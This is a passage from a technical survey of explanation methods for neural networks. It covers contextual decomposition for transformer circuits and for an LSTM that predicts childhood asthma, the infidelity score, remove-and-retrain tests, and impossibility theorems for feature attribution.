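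This is the same problem as the half-open gate in the subtraction network. An attention weight, like a gate, controls how much content gets through, and CD replaces that weight with the one the network would use if the rest of the text had no influence. The transformer version therefore does not solve the linearisation problem. It also adds practical adjustments. For example, where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have opposite signs and the calculation might become unstable, it sets one to zero and assigns the whole sum to the other.

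The inaccuracy matters less here because Hsu and colleagues use CD only to propose the circuit. They then test the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average or altered output, and measuring how much of the network's original performance remains. The LSTM scores for reviews and verbs were never tested by intervening on the network.

They used three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out circuits by hand. In one, a small version of GPT-2 has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The scores separated heads in the manual circuits from the others with an average ROC AUC of 97%, meaning a head from the manual circuit would outrank a head outside it about 97 times in 100. The method took seconds, while an older search took hours. It also needed fewer heads than a gradient-based method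 to match the full network, although the manual circuits outperformed both at the same size. Each head's score measures the size of its effect but not the direction, so the method can select heads that work against the right answer.

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) dealt with that limitation in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*. They scored each head positively if it supported the correct label and negatively if it opposed it, much as the LSTM method had done for phrases. They also dropped the need for specially altered sentences, which are easy to write for "Mary and John" but not for ordinary text, and computed the average outputs from equal numbers of examples of each label. For Indonesian sentiment classification, they found circuits of about 63 of the 512 heads in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Keeping only those heads preserved 81% of the model's accuracy, compared with 43%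 for the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. Disabling the circuit's heads reduced accuracy by 53%, compared with 14% for the random heads.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues report a less favourable result in *CircuitKIT* (July 2026), where they tested their own implementation of the method on the "Mary and John" task. The circuit reproduced the network's behaviour almost completely, scoring 0.894 and 1.000 on two tests of this, but its 15 highest-ranked parts included none of the 15 heads in the standard manual circuit. Twelve of those parts were feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Hsu and colleagues had not ranked feed-forward layers, so the result does not directly contradict their 97%. In the same comparison, three gradient-based methods recovered between 60% and 67% of the manual circuit's heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that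 a method based on integrated gradients has the best average score on a wider benchmark for finding circuits.

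## Childhood asthma: scoring hospital visits with contextual decomposition

A hospital record is a sequence of visits, much as a sentence is a sequence of words, and a run of visits corresponds to a phrase. AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues (2019) therefore applied contextual decomposition (CD) to patient records in *Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs*. They trained LSTMs to predict which young children with breathing problems would have asthma at school age, then scored how much single visits and runs of visits contributed to each prediction.

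### The children and the models

The records came from Cerner Health Facts, a database of 43 million patients seen at 561 US health-care facilities between 2000 and 2013. AlSaad and colleagues began with 323,555 children whose records contained a code for respiratory symptoms such as a cough. They kept the 11,071 children (about 3 per cent) who had such a symptom and more than two visits before age 5, and whose records continued to at least age 8.

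Of these children, 6,159 were cases, with at least one asthma diagnosis after age 6. The other 4,912 were controls, with no asthma diagnosis for at least three years after age 6. Either group could include children who had been diagnosed with asthma before age 5.

Each visit enters the network as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every diagnosis code the clinician recorded. The more detailed coding scheme had 3,318 codes, and a typical visit contained about two of them. The network receives the order of the visits but not their dates, so two visits a week apart look the same as two a year apart.

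The researchers trained an ordinary LSTM and a bidirectional one on 55 per cent of the children, used 15 per cent to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 30 per cent. The table gives the AUC averaged over ten runs. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random control.

| Model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.831 | 0.824–0.838 |
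| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.819 | 0.811–0.827 |
| Logistic regression | 0.702 | 0.692–0.712 |

Both LSTMs clearly beat logistic regression, but reading the record in both directions did not improve the predictions.

### One decomposition for each direction

A bidirectional LSTM consists of two LSTMs with separate weights. One reads the visits from first to last, and the other reads them from last to first. The classifier places their final hidden states side by side and multiplies them by its output weights. AlSaad and colleagues run CD once in each direction, with the same visits as the chosen group $S$, and join the results at the output. With arrows for the two directions and $W_j$ for the output weights of class $j$:

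$$\text{score}_j(S) = W_j \cdot [\overrightarrow{\beta}, \overleftarrow{\beta}] = \overrightarrow{W}_j \cdot \overrightarrow{\beta} + \overleftarrow{W}_j \cdot \overleftarrow{\beta}$$

The two remainders combine in the same way. The extension needs no new rule for splitting gates, because the two networks never multiply each other's states. Arras and colleagues had used CD to score words in a bidirectional LSTM earlier in 2019.

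The second direction does affect which visits can score highly. Suppose a record has ten visits, each visit writes the same content in both directions, and the biases alone hold every forget gate at 0.8. The forward network keeps all of the last visit's content but $0.8^9 \approx 0.13$ of the first visit's. The backward network does the reverse. Summing the two directions gives the first and last visits a weight of 1.13 each and the fifth visit a weight of 0.74.

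This example casts doubt on one of the paper's explanations. AlSaad and colleagues found the bidirectional model's scores more clinically relevant than the ordinary LSTM's for some children. They suggest that reading the visits backwards gives recent ones more importance, as a doctor would. But a backward network reads the recent visits first, so their influence has the most steps to fade. If the classifier uses the backward network's final state, reading backwards should favour the oldest visits.

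The researchers also rank visits by their contribution to the asthma score alone, although with two classes the predicted probability depends on the difference between the asthma and no-asthma scores. A visit that adds 0.5 to the asthma score and 0.7 to the no-asthma score would receive a positive attribution, even though it lowers the odds of asthma by 18 per cent. Subtracting each visit's contribution to the no-asthma score from its contribution to the asthma score would correct this.

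### Searching for the most predictive run of visits

AlSaad and colleagues mainly wanted to credit groups of visits, since a doctor may learn more from a period of illness than from any single appointment. Their search has four steps:

1. Choose a set of window sizes, such as two, three and four visits.
2. Slide a window of each size along the record, one visit at a time.
3. Compute the CD score of the visits inside each window.
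4. Return the window with the highest score.

A record of 14 visits contains 105 runs of consecutive visits, and each one needs its own CD pass. The amount of computation is manageable because few records contain more than a few dozen visits. The search cannot select two important visits without including the irrelevant ones between them.

For one child with 14 visits, no single visit stood out, but visits 1 to 4 had the highest score as a group. The codes for these visits included congenital anomalies and asthma before the age of 1, followed by sleep disorders and respiratory symptoms. The researchers present this as useful information that the scores for individual visits did not provide.

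Simple addition could give the same result. Suppose six visits have separate scores of 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.1 and do not interact. Visits 1 to 4 have the highest total, 0.6, because a longer run would include the negative visit. If every visit had a positive score, the longest window would have the highest total. To show that the network combined the visits, the researchers would have to subtract the separate scores from the group's score, as Murdoch and colleagues did for negation. The asthma researchers did not report this interaction, so the highlighted period may only be a cluster of weak, independent signs of asthma.

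### Planting an artificial visit

To validate the scores, AlSaad and colleagues invented a diagnosis code and created a visit containing only that code. They added this visit to each case's record with probability $p$ and to each control's record with probability $1-p$. They trained both models on the altered data for values of $p$ from 1 to 0.5, with five random seeds each, and counted how often CD gave the artificial visit the highest score in the record.

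When $p$ is 1, every case has the artificial visit and no control does. CD correctly ranked the visit first in 100% of cases. When $p$ is 0.5, the visit is equally common in both groups and does not help distinguish them. CD ranked it first in 0% of cases, which is also correct. A random ranking would have put it first in roughly a tenth of the records.

Between these extremes, nobody knows how often the artificial visit should come first. Its presence multiplies the odds of asthma by $p/(1-p)$, which is 9 when $p$ is 0.9, 4 when $p$ is 0.8 and only 1.5 when $p$ is 0.6. Suppose CD ranks it first for 70 per cent of children at one of these values. There are several possible reasons for the other 30 per cent:

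- The network did not learn to rely on the artificial code.
- The network learned the code's value correctly, but those children had another visit that counted for more, such as an asthma diagnosis.
- The network relied most on the artificial visit, and CD failed to report it.

All three lower the measured success rate, but only a failure to report it would be an error in CD. The same ambiguity affects the comparison between the models. When $p$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, CD ranked the artificial visit first more often for the bidirectional LSTM. The researchers suggest that this model is less sensitive to the visit's position. The two networks may also have learned to rely on the code to different degrees, in which case CD could be describing both correctly.

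The success rate can exceed the model's accuracy on cases, which the researchers treat as its upper limit. If the artificial visit raises a child's predicted risk from 20 to 40 per cent, the model still misclassifies the child, but CD would be right to rank the visit first. A better reference would be the visit whose deletion most lowers the trained network's predicted risk. The researchers could find it by deleting each visit in turn, then check whether CD ranks it first.

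Even the perfect result at $p = 1$ is modest, because simply counting which codes accompany asthma would also pick out the artificial visit at $p = 1$ and ignore it at $p = 0.5$, without using the network. The test also plants only one visit, so it does not check the scores for groups of visits. A rule that depends on two visits together, like the word pairs that other researchers planted in film reviews, would test those scores directly.

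### How much agreement would chance produce?

The second check compares CD with logistic regression. The researchers took the diagnosis codes that were significantly associated with higher odds of asthma (an odds ratio above 1). They sorted these codes into four bands of importance and scored each visit by adding up the values of its codes. For 5,000 children with asthma, they checked whether CD's top visit was among the three visits with the highest scores.

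CD's top visit was also the reference's top visit in 60% of cases, among its top two in 80% and among its top three in 90%. A visit chosen at random from a record of $n$ visits falls in the top three with probability $3/n$, so these figures mean little without the record lengths.

| | Top visit | One of top two | One of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance, 14 visits | 7% | 14% | 21% |
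| Chance, 10 visits | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance, 4 visits | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Chance, 3 visits | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Cases had 10.2 visits on average, but the chance level for the whole group is higher than the figure in the row for 10 visits, because short records raise it more than long ones lower it. For example, if half the children had 4 visits and half had 16, the average would be 10, but a random choice would land in the top three 47% of the time. The study does not report the distribution of record lengths, so the 90% is hard to interpret.

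The 60% is more informative because it shows that CD and the reference agree well beyond chance. Every child in the study had at least three visits, so a random choice would match the top visit at most a third of the time.

Part of this agreement may come from how the researchers built the reference. It adds up codes, so a visit with several respiratory diagnoses scores highly almost automatically. Choosing the visit with the most such diagnoses might match the reference nearly as well. The four bands also create ties whenever a child has the same diagnosis at several visits, and the paper gives no rule for breaking them. The reference also ignores codes that make asthma less likely.

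AlSaad and colleagues justify the comparison by saying that people generally treat logistic regression coefficients as a gold standard when the model is accurate enough. But their logistic regression performed far worse than the LSTM, so the objection to using logistic regression as a reference for film reviews is even stronger here.

A smaller concern is that the result mostly describes children from the training and validation data, because the sample included 5,000 children and the test set contained only about 1,850 cases.

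### Earlier asthma as the main evidence

AlSaad and colleagues also listed the kinds of visit that most often received the highest score in correctly predicted cases. For the LSTM, an asthma code alone made up 40% of the list. Nine of the ten entries included an asthma code, and together they accounted for 89%. The exception was a visit for breathing difficulties. The top five two-visit patterns for each model all included asthma.

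The bidirectional model's list of single visits also starts with asthma, at 34%, but its figures are unreliable because the percentages add up to 111, one entry appears twice, and an entry with 21% is listed below one with 15%.

The researchers note that these patterns match known risk factors for asthma at school age. This agreement makes the explanations plausible but limits their clinical value, because a doctor can already see an earlier asthma diagnosis in the record. Explanations would be more useful for children with repeated symptoms and no diagnosis yet, but the study doesn't report AUC or attribution results separately for them.

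Another example shows how a doctor might be misled. One child whose outcome the network predicted correctly had 19 visits, and CD gave the highest scores to visits 15 to 19, which included pneumonia and asthma. The researchers conclude that the older visits are not very relevant for this patient and that the display could spare a physician from checking the full history. The scores support only the narrower claim that the older visits contributed little by themselves to this network's output. An early illness could still be medically important. It could also affect the prediction by changing how the gates handle later visits, but CD leaves this effect out of the earlier visit's score.

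A removal test would be easy to run here. If the first 14 visits hardly matter to the network, deleting them should leave the predicted risk almost unchanged. Records vary in length, so a child with fewer visits is a less unusual input than a review with words missing. The paper reports no such test. It also reports no trial with clinicians, so there is no evidence that the coloured timeline saves them time or improves their decisions.

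The researchers acknowledge that diagnosis codes identify children with asthma only moderately well compared with a careful review of the medical record, so the labels contain errors. They studied a single cohort and say that wider claims would require other datasets, diseases and age groups. They also note that cases made up 56 per cent of the cohort, an unusually high share.

### Clinical uses since 2019

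CD has had little clinical use since then. AlSaad's 2022 thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Prediction of Clinical Outcomes*, uses CD and attention together to explain predictions by code and by visit, on tasks including asthma and preterm birth. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied CD to an LSTM trained on patient records.

Researchers with similar networks have mostly used methods other than contextual decomposition. *Deep learning model for personalized prediction of positive MRSA culture* (2024) used integrated gradients to score each event in a patient's history, and its researchers reviewed the scores for ten patients. *TA-RNN* (2024) used attention weights to measure the importance of visits, and for most patients these weights were concentrated on the last two of six visits. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) used integrated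 gradients for attribution in a user study that also included counterfactuals and rules.

CD needs only one pass per visit, so the amount of computation does not explain why it is missing from this work. By contrast, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) found LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, computationally infeasible for clinical time series.

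The main clinical work on CD now concerns transformers. In *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on 2,907 pathology reports from prostate cancer operations to identify the primary Gleason score, which grades the cancer. The model was right 85.8% of the time. Their version of CD keeps the attention weights the network used and splits only the content they weight, so it avoids the distorted weights of the later version for "Mary and John" sentences.

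CD selected a circuit of 30 attention heads, each at a particular position in the text. With everything else replaced by average values, the circuit recovered 46.0% of the full model's score for the correct class. A circuit found by path patching, an established search method, recovered 41.9%, and random heads recovered about 1%. The path-patching circuit had only 18 heads, so its lower score is not evidence that CD chose better heads. Heads near the output attended mainly to punctuation and to words such as "grade" and "pattern", while heads in earlier layers attended to the Gleason numbers themselves.

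Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, grade this application on five levels of evidence. Yu helped develop both the original CD and the transformer version, so the assessment is not independent, but it is fairly critical. They report that urologists reviewed the highlighted words, which included relevant diagnostic criteria, and that the words helped them tell better models from worse ones. They give no figures for this review. In the 2024 experiment with people, eleven graduate students judged explanations for film reviews and news articles. The highlighting is based on the selected heads' attention, not on CD scores for the words.

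Sanchez and Yu object that a circuit describes the flow of computation, and that there is no clear evidence clinicians can consistently translate it into diagnostic reasons. They rate the method as partly meeting the first four levels. It does not address the fifth, which requires someone to act on the explanations and confirm a benefit, such as better health outcomes.

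## Measuring explanations by removal: the infidelity score and retraining

A removal test on the asthma LSTM would delete some of a child's visits and compare the new predicted risk with the old one. The tester needs a rule for how much the risk should change, given the deleted visits' scores, and a network that still gives sensible predictions on the shortened record. The infidelity score is one such rule, and retraining is the best-known attempt to get such a network.

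### Comparing predicted and observed changes

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which inputs an explanation ranks highest. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also test the size of each score. They subtract a perturbation $I$ from the input $x$ and compare the resulting fall in the output with the fall that the attribution $\phi$ predicts:

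$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The expectation is an average over perturbations that the tester chooses, such as deleting random groups of words or adding noise to every input value. The product $I^\top\phi$ multiplies each score by the amount removed, so $\phi$ describes an effect per unit of input. Multiplying $\phi$ by the input gives the effect of removing that input completely, which is the kind of quantity that occlusion measures.

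Take the function $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. Removing the first input, the second or both lowers the output from 1 to 0 in every case. If the three removals are equally likely, scores $a$ and $b$ have an infidelity of

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2 + (a+b-1)^2\big]$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2a + b = 2$ and $a + 2b = 2$, so the best scores are 2/3 each. They predict a fall of 2/3 for each single removal and 4/3 for the joint one. Every prediction is wrong by 1/3, so the infidelity is 1/9.

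A third number removes the error. Give both inputs a score of 1 and add an interaction term of −1 that applies only when both are missing. The joint prediction is then $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and the infidelity is zero. The "not bad" network has the same structure, and its best pair of word scores has an infidelity of 0.037. (An interaction measured by removing inputs has the opposite sign from one measured by adding them.)

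A perfect fit is easy here, because three free numbers can match any three changes. Ten words allow 1,023 removals, and an explanation with 1,023 terms could match them all. A useful explanation has to bring the error close to zero with only a few interactions.

### The best attribution depends on the perturbations

The same derivation works for any function. Write $\Delta(I)$ for the observed change $f(x) - f(x-I)$. The infidelity is quadratic in $\phi$, and its derivative is zero when $\mathbb{E}[I(I^\top\phi - \Delta(I))] = 0$. Solving for $\phi$ gives

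$$\phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[I\, \Delta(I)]$$

This is ordinary least-squares regression without a constant, with the perturbations as inputs and the output changes as targets. The inverse exists only if the perturbations span the input space. Yeh and colleagues replace $\Delta(I)$ with an equal quantity, $I^\top$ times the average gradient on the straight line from $x - I$ to $x$. This shows that the best attribution is a weighted average of integrated gradients over many baselines.

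Now suppose we remove both inputs in the example with probability $p$, and each input alone with probability $(1-p)/2$. Infidelity is lowest when each input's score is $(1+p)/(1+3p)$, and its minimum value is $p(1-p)/(1+3p)$.

| Probability of joint removal | Best score for each input | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.111 |
| 0.8 | 0.529 | 0.047 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0.5 | approaching 0 |

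The first row is occlusion and the last is the Shapley value. If the tester always removes both inputs, any two scores that add up to 1 are perfect, including 1 and 0, because the test checks only the total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about scoring methods by completeness, since methods designed to be complete pass trivially.

Yeh and colleagues prove the general versions. The best attribution is occlusion when inputs are removed one at a time, the gradient when single inputs are changed very slightly, and the Shapley value when all possible subsets of inputs are weighted in a particular way. Much of the disagreement between standard methods is therefore about which changes to the input matter.

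The size of the perturbations also matters. If each removal in the example takes away 0.1 instead of 1, the best scores are 0.967 and the infidelity falls from 1/9 to 1/90,000. It falls because the function's interaction has little effect over such a short distance, not because the function is simpler. Infidelity scores are therefore comparable only when the tests used the same perturbations.

### Sensitivity and smoothing

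Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with a second score, max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most $r$:

$$\text{SENS}(\Phi) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

An explanation that changes a lot when the input barely changes is hard to trust. But an explainer that returns the same numbers for every input is useless even though it has a perfect sensitivity of zero, so a sensitivity score means little without an infidelity score.

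Smoothing can reduce both sensitivity and infidelity. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the explanations of the noisy copies. The smoothed explanation's sensitivity is at most the average sensitivity of the original explanations nearby. Its infidelity can fall because errors can cancel. Suppose a perturbation changes the output by 2 at two neighbouring inputs, and the explanations there predict changes of 3 and 1. Each has a squared error of 1, but their average is correct. If both had predicted 3, averaging would not have helped, because the errors would have been in the same direction.

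The corresponding theorem bounds the smoothed infidelity by the average nearby infidelity times $C_2/(1 - 2\sqrt{C_1})$. $C_1$ is small when the model's response varies much less across the neighbourhood than the explanation's error, and $C_2$ is small when errors cancel. The paper states the condition $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, but the guarantee applies only when $C_1$ is below 1/4, because the denominator must be positive.

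In the main experiments, Yeh and colleagues removed random squares from images and measured infidelity on three datasets.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| The same, smoothed | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| The same, smoothed | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not run |
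| Attribution that minimises infidelity | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The method in the last row is guaranteed the best score because it optimises the score in the table. When the researchers switched to the perturbations behind Shapley values, SHAP had the lowest infidelity instead. Smoothing helped in nearly every comparison, although some of the gains were tiny. Low infidelity did not always come with low sensitivity. On ImageNet, the attribution with the lowest infidelity had the highest sensitivity, at 1.33 compared with 1.16 for gradient times input.

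They also tested whether explanations with low infidelity help people see what a network relies on. Each picture showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied on the image and another on the caption, and sixteen people used the explanations to work out which half the network was using. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the participants were right 47% of the time with gradients, 53% with integrated gradients and 88% with the attribution that minimises infidelity.

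Each figure comes from only 32 answers, but the last gap is large. In this test the perturbation removed one half of the picture or the other, so the winning attribution measured the effect of removing each half, which was exactly what people needed to know. The result is good evidence for matching the perturbation to the question, but weaker evidence that low infidelity under some other perturbation would help. Adversarial infidelity learning applies the idea of a removal test during training, where an explainer competes with a second network.

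Infidelity can also disagree with the older measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how the three rank the same pair of explanations differently. Suppose the output is $x_1 + 0.9x_2$ and both inputs are 1. One explanation gives the inputs scores of 0.94 and 0.96, and another gives them 10 and 1. The first is far better on infidelity because its scores are close to the true effects of deleting each input, which are 1 and 0.9. The second is better on comprehensiveness because it ranks $x_1$ first, and deleting $x_1$ lowers the output more than deleting $x_2$ does. The second explanation is therefore more useful to a reader who wants a short list of important inputs, while the first is better for predicting effects.

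### Why retrain the network?

None of these scores solves the off-distribution problem. A low infidelity score meets the agreement condition that Madsen and colleagues set in 2026, but it does not show that their validity condition is met, which requires that training prepared the network for the altered inputs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious the problem is for images. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network on pictures altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the altered pictures, and the first network had failed mainly because they were unlike the pictures it was trained on.

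Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), builds on this comparison:

1. Compute an attribution for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of each picture's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training set, and measure their accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Compare the result with removing random pixels.

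If an attribution method ranks features well, removing the top-ranked ones should lower a network's accuracy more than removing features at random. Hooker and colleagues first tried this test on artificial data with 16 features, using the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 uninformative features above the 4 informative ones. Accuracy dropped early when they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good, but after retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

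They then tested 18 attribution methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each setting. The table gives ImageNet accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| Randomly | 63.5 |
| By an edge filter that ignores the network | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 |
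| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 69.8 |
| Gradient, squared and then smoothed | 11.1 |
| Variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 10.4 |

Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random removal. Smoothing, which had lowered infidelity, made integrated gradients even worse. Squaring the scores before averaging them made the gradient one of the best methods. Squaring makes the ranking ignore the sign, so pixels that count strongly against a class are also removed early. But squaring without smoothing gave results only slightly better than random, and Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain the rest of the gain.

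Part of the two successful methods' advantage may come from the test itself. They tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the picture. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a retrained network can recover much more of what was removed when the gaps are scattered. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry attributions. An attribution that marks a broad patch may therefore score higher than a more precise one without describing the network better.

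### Retraining on reviews and hospital notes

Redundancy is also a problem in text. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a correct explanation might pick out "great". If we remove that word and retrain the network, it can still infer the sentiment from "liked", so accuracy hardly changes and the explanation appears to have failed.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) propose Recursive ROAR to avoid this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. It masks the top 10% of words, retrains the network, computes new attributions from it, and masks another 10%. If the retrained network relies on "liked", a faithful method should now rank that word highly, so it is masked in the next round. On Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the true order of importance, but the original ROAR did not.

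They tested a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer and RoBERTa, a transformer, on eight text datasets. To summarise each curve in one number, they compared areas:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with every word masked}}$$

If performance averages 70 under random masking, 55 under the method's masking and 40 with every word masked, the score is $100 \times (70-55)/(70-40) = 50$. Random masking scores 0, and a negative score means the method did worse than random masking.

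Two of the datasets contain clinical text from MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised hospital records. One task is to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia, and the other is to detect diabetes. The records average about 2,200 words. The LSTM reached F1 scores of 88 and 81, above RoBERTa's 86 and 76, although RoBERTa could process only the first 512 tokens of each record. The table shows the LSTM's scores on these two tasks and four others.

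| Task | Attention | Gradient length | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia records | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes records | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Treebank film reviews | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| IMDB film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Questions that need three facts | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

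No method ranks first on every task. Integrated gradients ranks first on both sets of film reviews and last on diabetes, where its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Scores also depend on the network. On the sentence-pair task, integrated gradients scores −13.9 for the LSTM and 56.7 for RoBERTa. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method for all text classifiers, and that users should measure faithfulness for their own task and model. They also conclude that integrated gradients, which takes about 50 times the computation of a plain gradient, is rarely worth the extra computation.

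The results for the two hospital tasks differ strikingly, given how similar the architecture, database and record lengths are. The maximum score of 100 requires performance to collapse as soon as any masking begins, which even a perfect ranking could not achieve if the signs of anaemia are spread over hundreds of words. A score of 7.6 therefore does not mean that attention is 7.6% faithful on anaemia.

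The recursion also works in large steps. In a record of 2,267 words, each round masks about 227 before importance is recalculated for the rest. Madsen and colleagues checked the effect by masking one token at a time, up to ten. For RoBERTa on diabetes, masking ten tokens chosen this way with integrated gradients lowered performance to 55%, while masking about 51 tokens in a single step left it at 65%. Smaller steps would therefore probably raise the faithfulness scores, but they require many more rounds of training. The ten-token result is also more relevant to a doctor who might read ten highlighted words.

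Labels can also distort the results, because the researchers compute each attribution for the correct class, as most benchmarks do. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, the retrained network can learn that a remaining "bad" indicates a positive review. Performance can then rise as more words are masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that this label leakage can only make a method look less faithful than it is, so it casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones.

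### Is it still the same model?

The most serious objection to retraining is that it tests a different network from the one the attribution described. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the results are still useful. If accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too, and if it doesn't, they were either uninformative or redundant.

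The reply is more convincing for explanations of the data than for explanations of the network. Suppose every record that mentions a drug's brand name also gives its generic name, and the trained LSTM uses only the brand name. Explanation A picks the brand name, and explanation B picks the generic name. After either deletion, a retrained network can use the remaining name, and the next round deletes that too. Both explanations produce the same curve, although only A was right about the original LSTM.

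Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say that Recursive ROAR evaluates an architecture on a task, while the variation between training runs indicates what to expect from a single network. That is enough to choose an explanation method for a new system, but a hospital that needs to know why its existing LSTM raised an alarm needs a different test.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the need for a second network by including texts with masked words when training the original, so that it can handle gaps. The test then applies the recursive procedure to that same network without retraining, and checks at each step that the masked text is still in-distribution. This requires a network that was trained this way, which rules out most LSTMs already in use. At Guide Labs, Madsen and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter language model, also trained with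 masked words, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. For hourly hospital measurements, a tester must also decide what value should represent a missing reading.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give another reason to change the training. A network's response to unfamiliar gaps depends partly on its random starting weights. Two networks that give the same answers on whole texts could therefore give different answers on texts with gaps, and their explanations would then differ for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Readers do not expect an explanation to depend on random starting weights.

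### Removal tests for text since 2025

Most recent work on text still deletes words from the input without retraining the model. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compares methods by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and describes both metrics as widely recognised to be reliable. That description is hard to reconcile with the wrapper that gave random words a high comprehensiveness score.

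*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies both measures to large language models before and after pruning some of their attention layers. It uses 200 random examples per dataset and interprets a negative comprehensiveness score as a sign that the attribution may be unfaithful, since removing the supposedly important words made the model more confident. Comparing two models this way is harder than comparing two explanations of one model, because a rise in comprehensiveness after pruning may mean either that the attributions improved or that the pruned model copes less well with incomplete text.

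Deleting the three highest-ranked phrases removes more words than deleting the three highest-ranked words, which gives phrase methods such as CD an unfair advantage in deletion tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) corrects for this by deleting the same number of distinct tokens for every type of explanation, and adds a baseline that deletes about as many at random. It then counts how often the predicted class changes. This count misses changes in probability that leave the class the same, such as a risk falling from 0.9 to 0.6.

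### When the scores add up but mislead

Better tests can reveal that an attribution is wrong, but some attributions cannot be used to answer certain questions at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

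Their question is how the output changes locally, when one input changes slightly. A loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. The proof assumes that the inputs are continuous and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it, which is usually true of ordinary neural networks.

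One input is enough to see the idea. Set the baseline to 0 and the actual input to 1, and consider three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ everywhere | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $1.25x$ up to 0.8, then constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| $1.5x$ up to 0.8, then $2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in every row, but a small increase in the input raises the first model's output, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's. The attribution accounts for the change in output between the baseline and the input, whereas the user wanted to know how the output would respond to a further change in the input.

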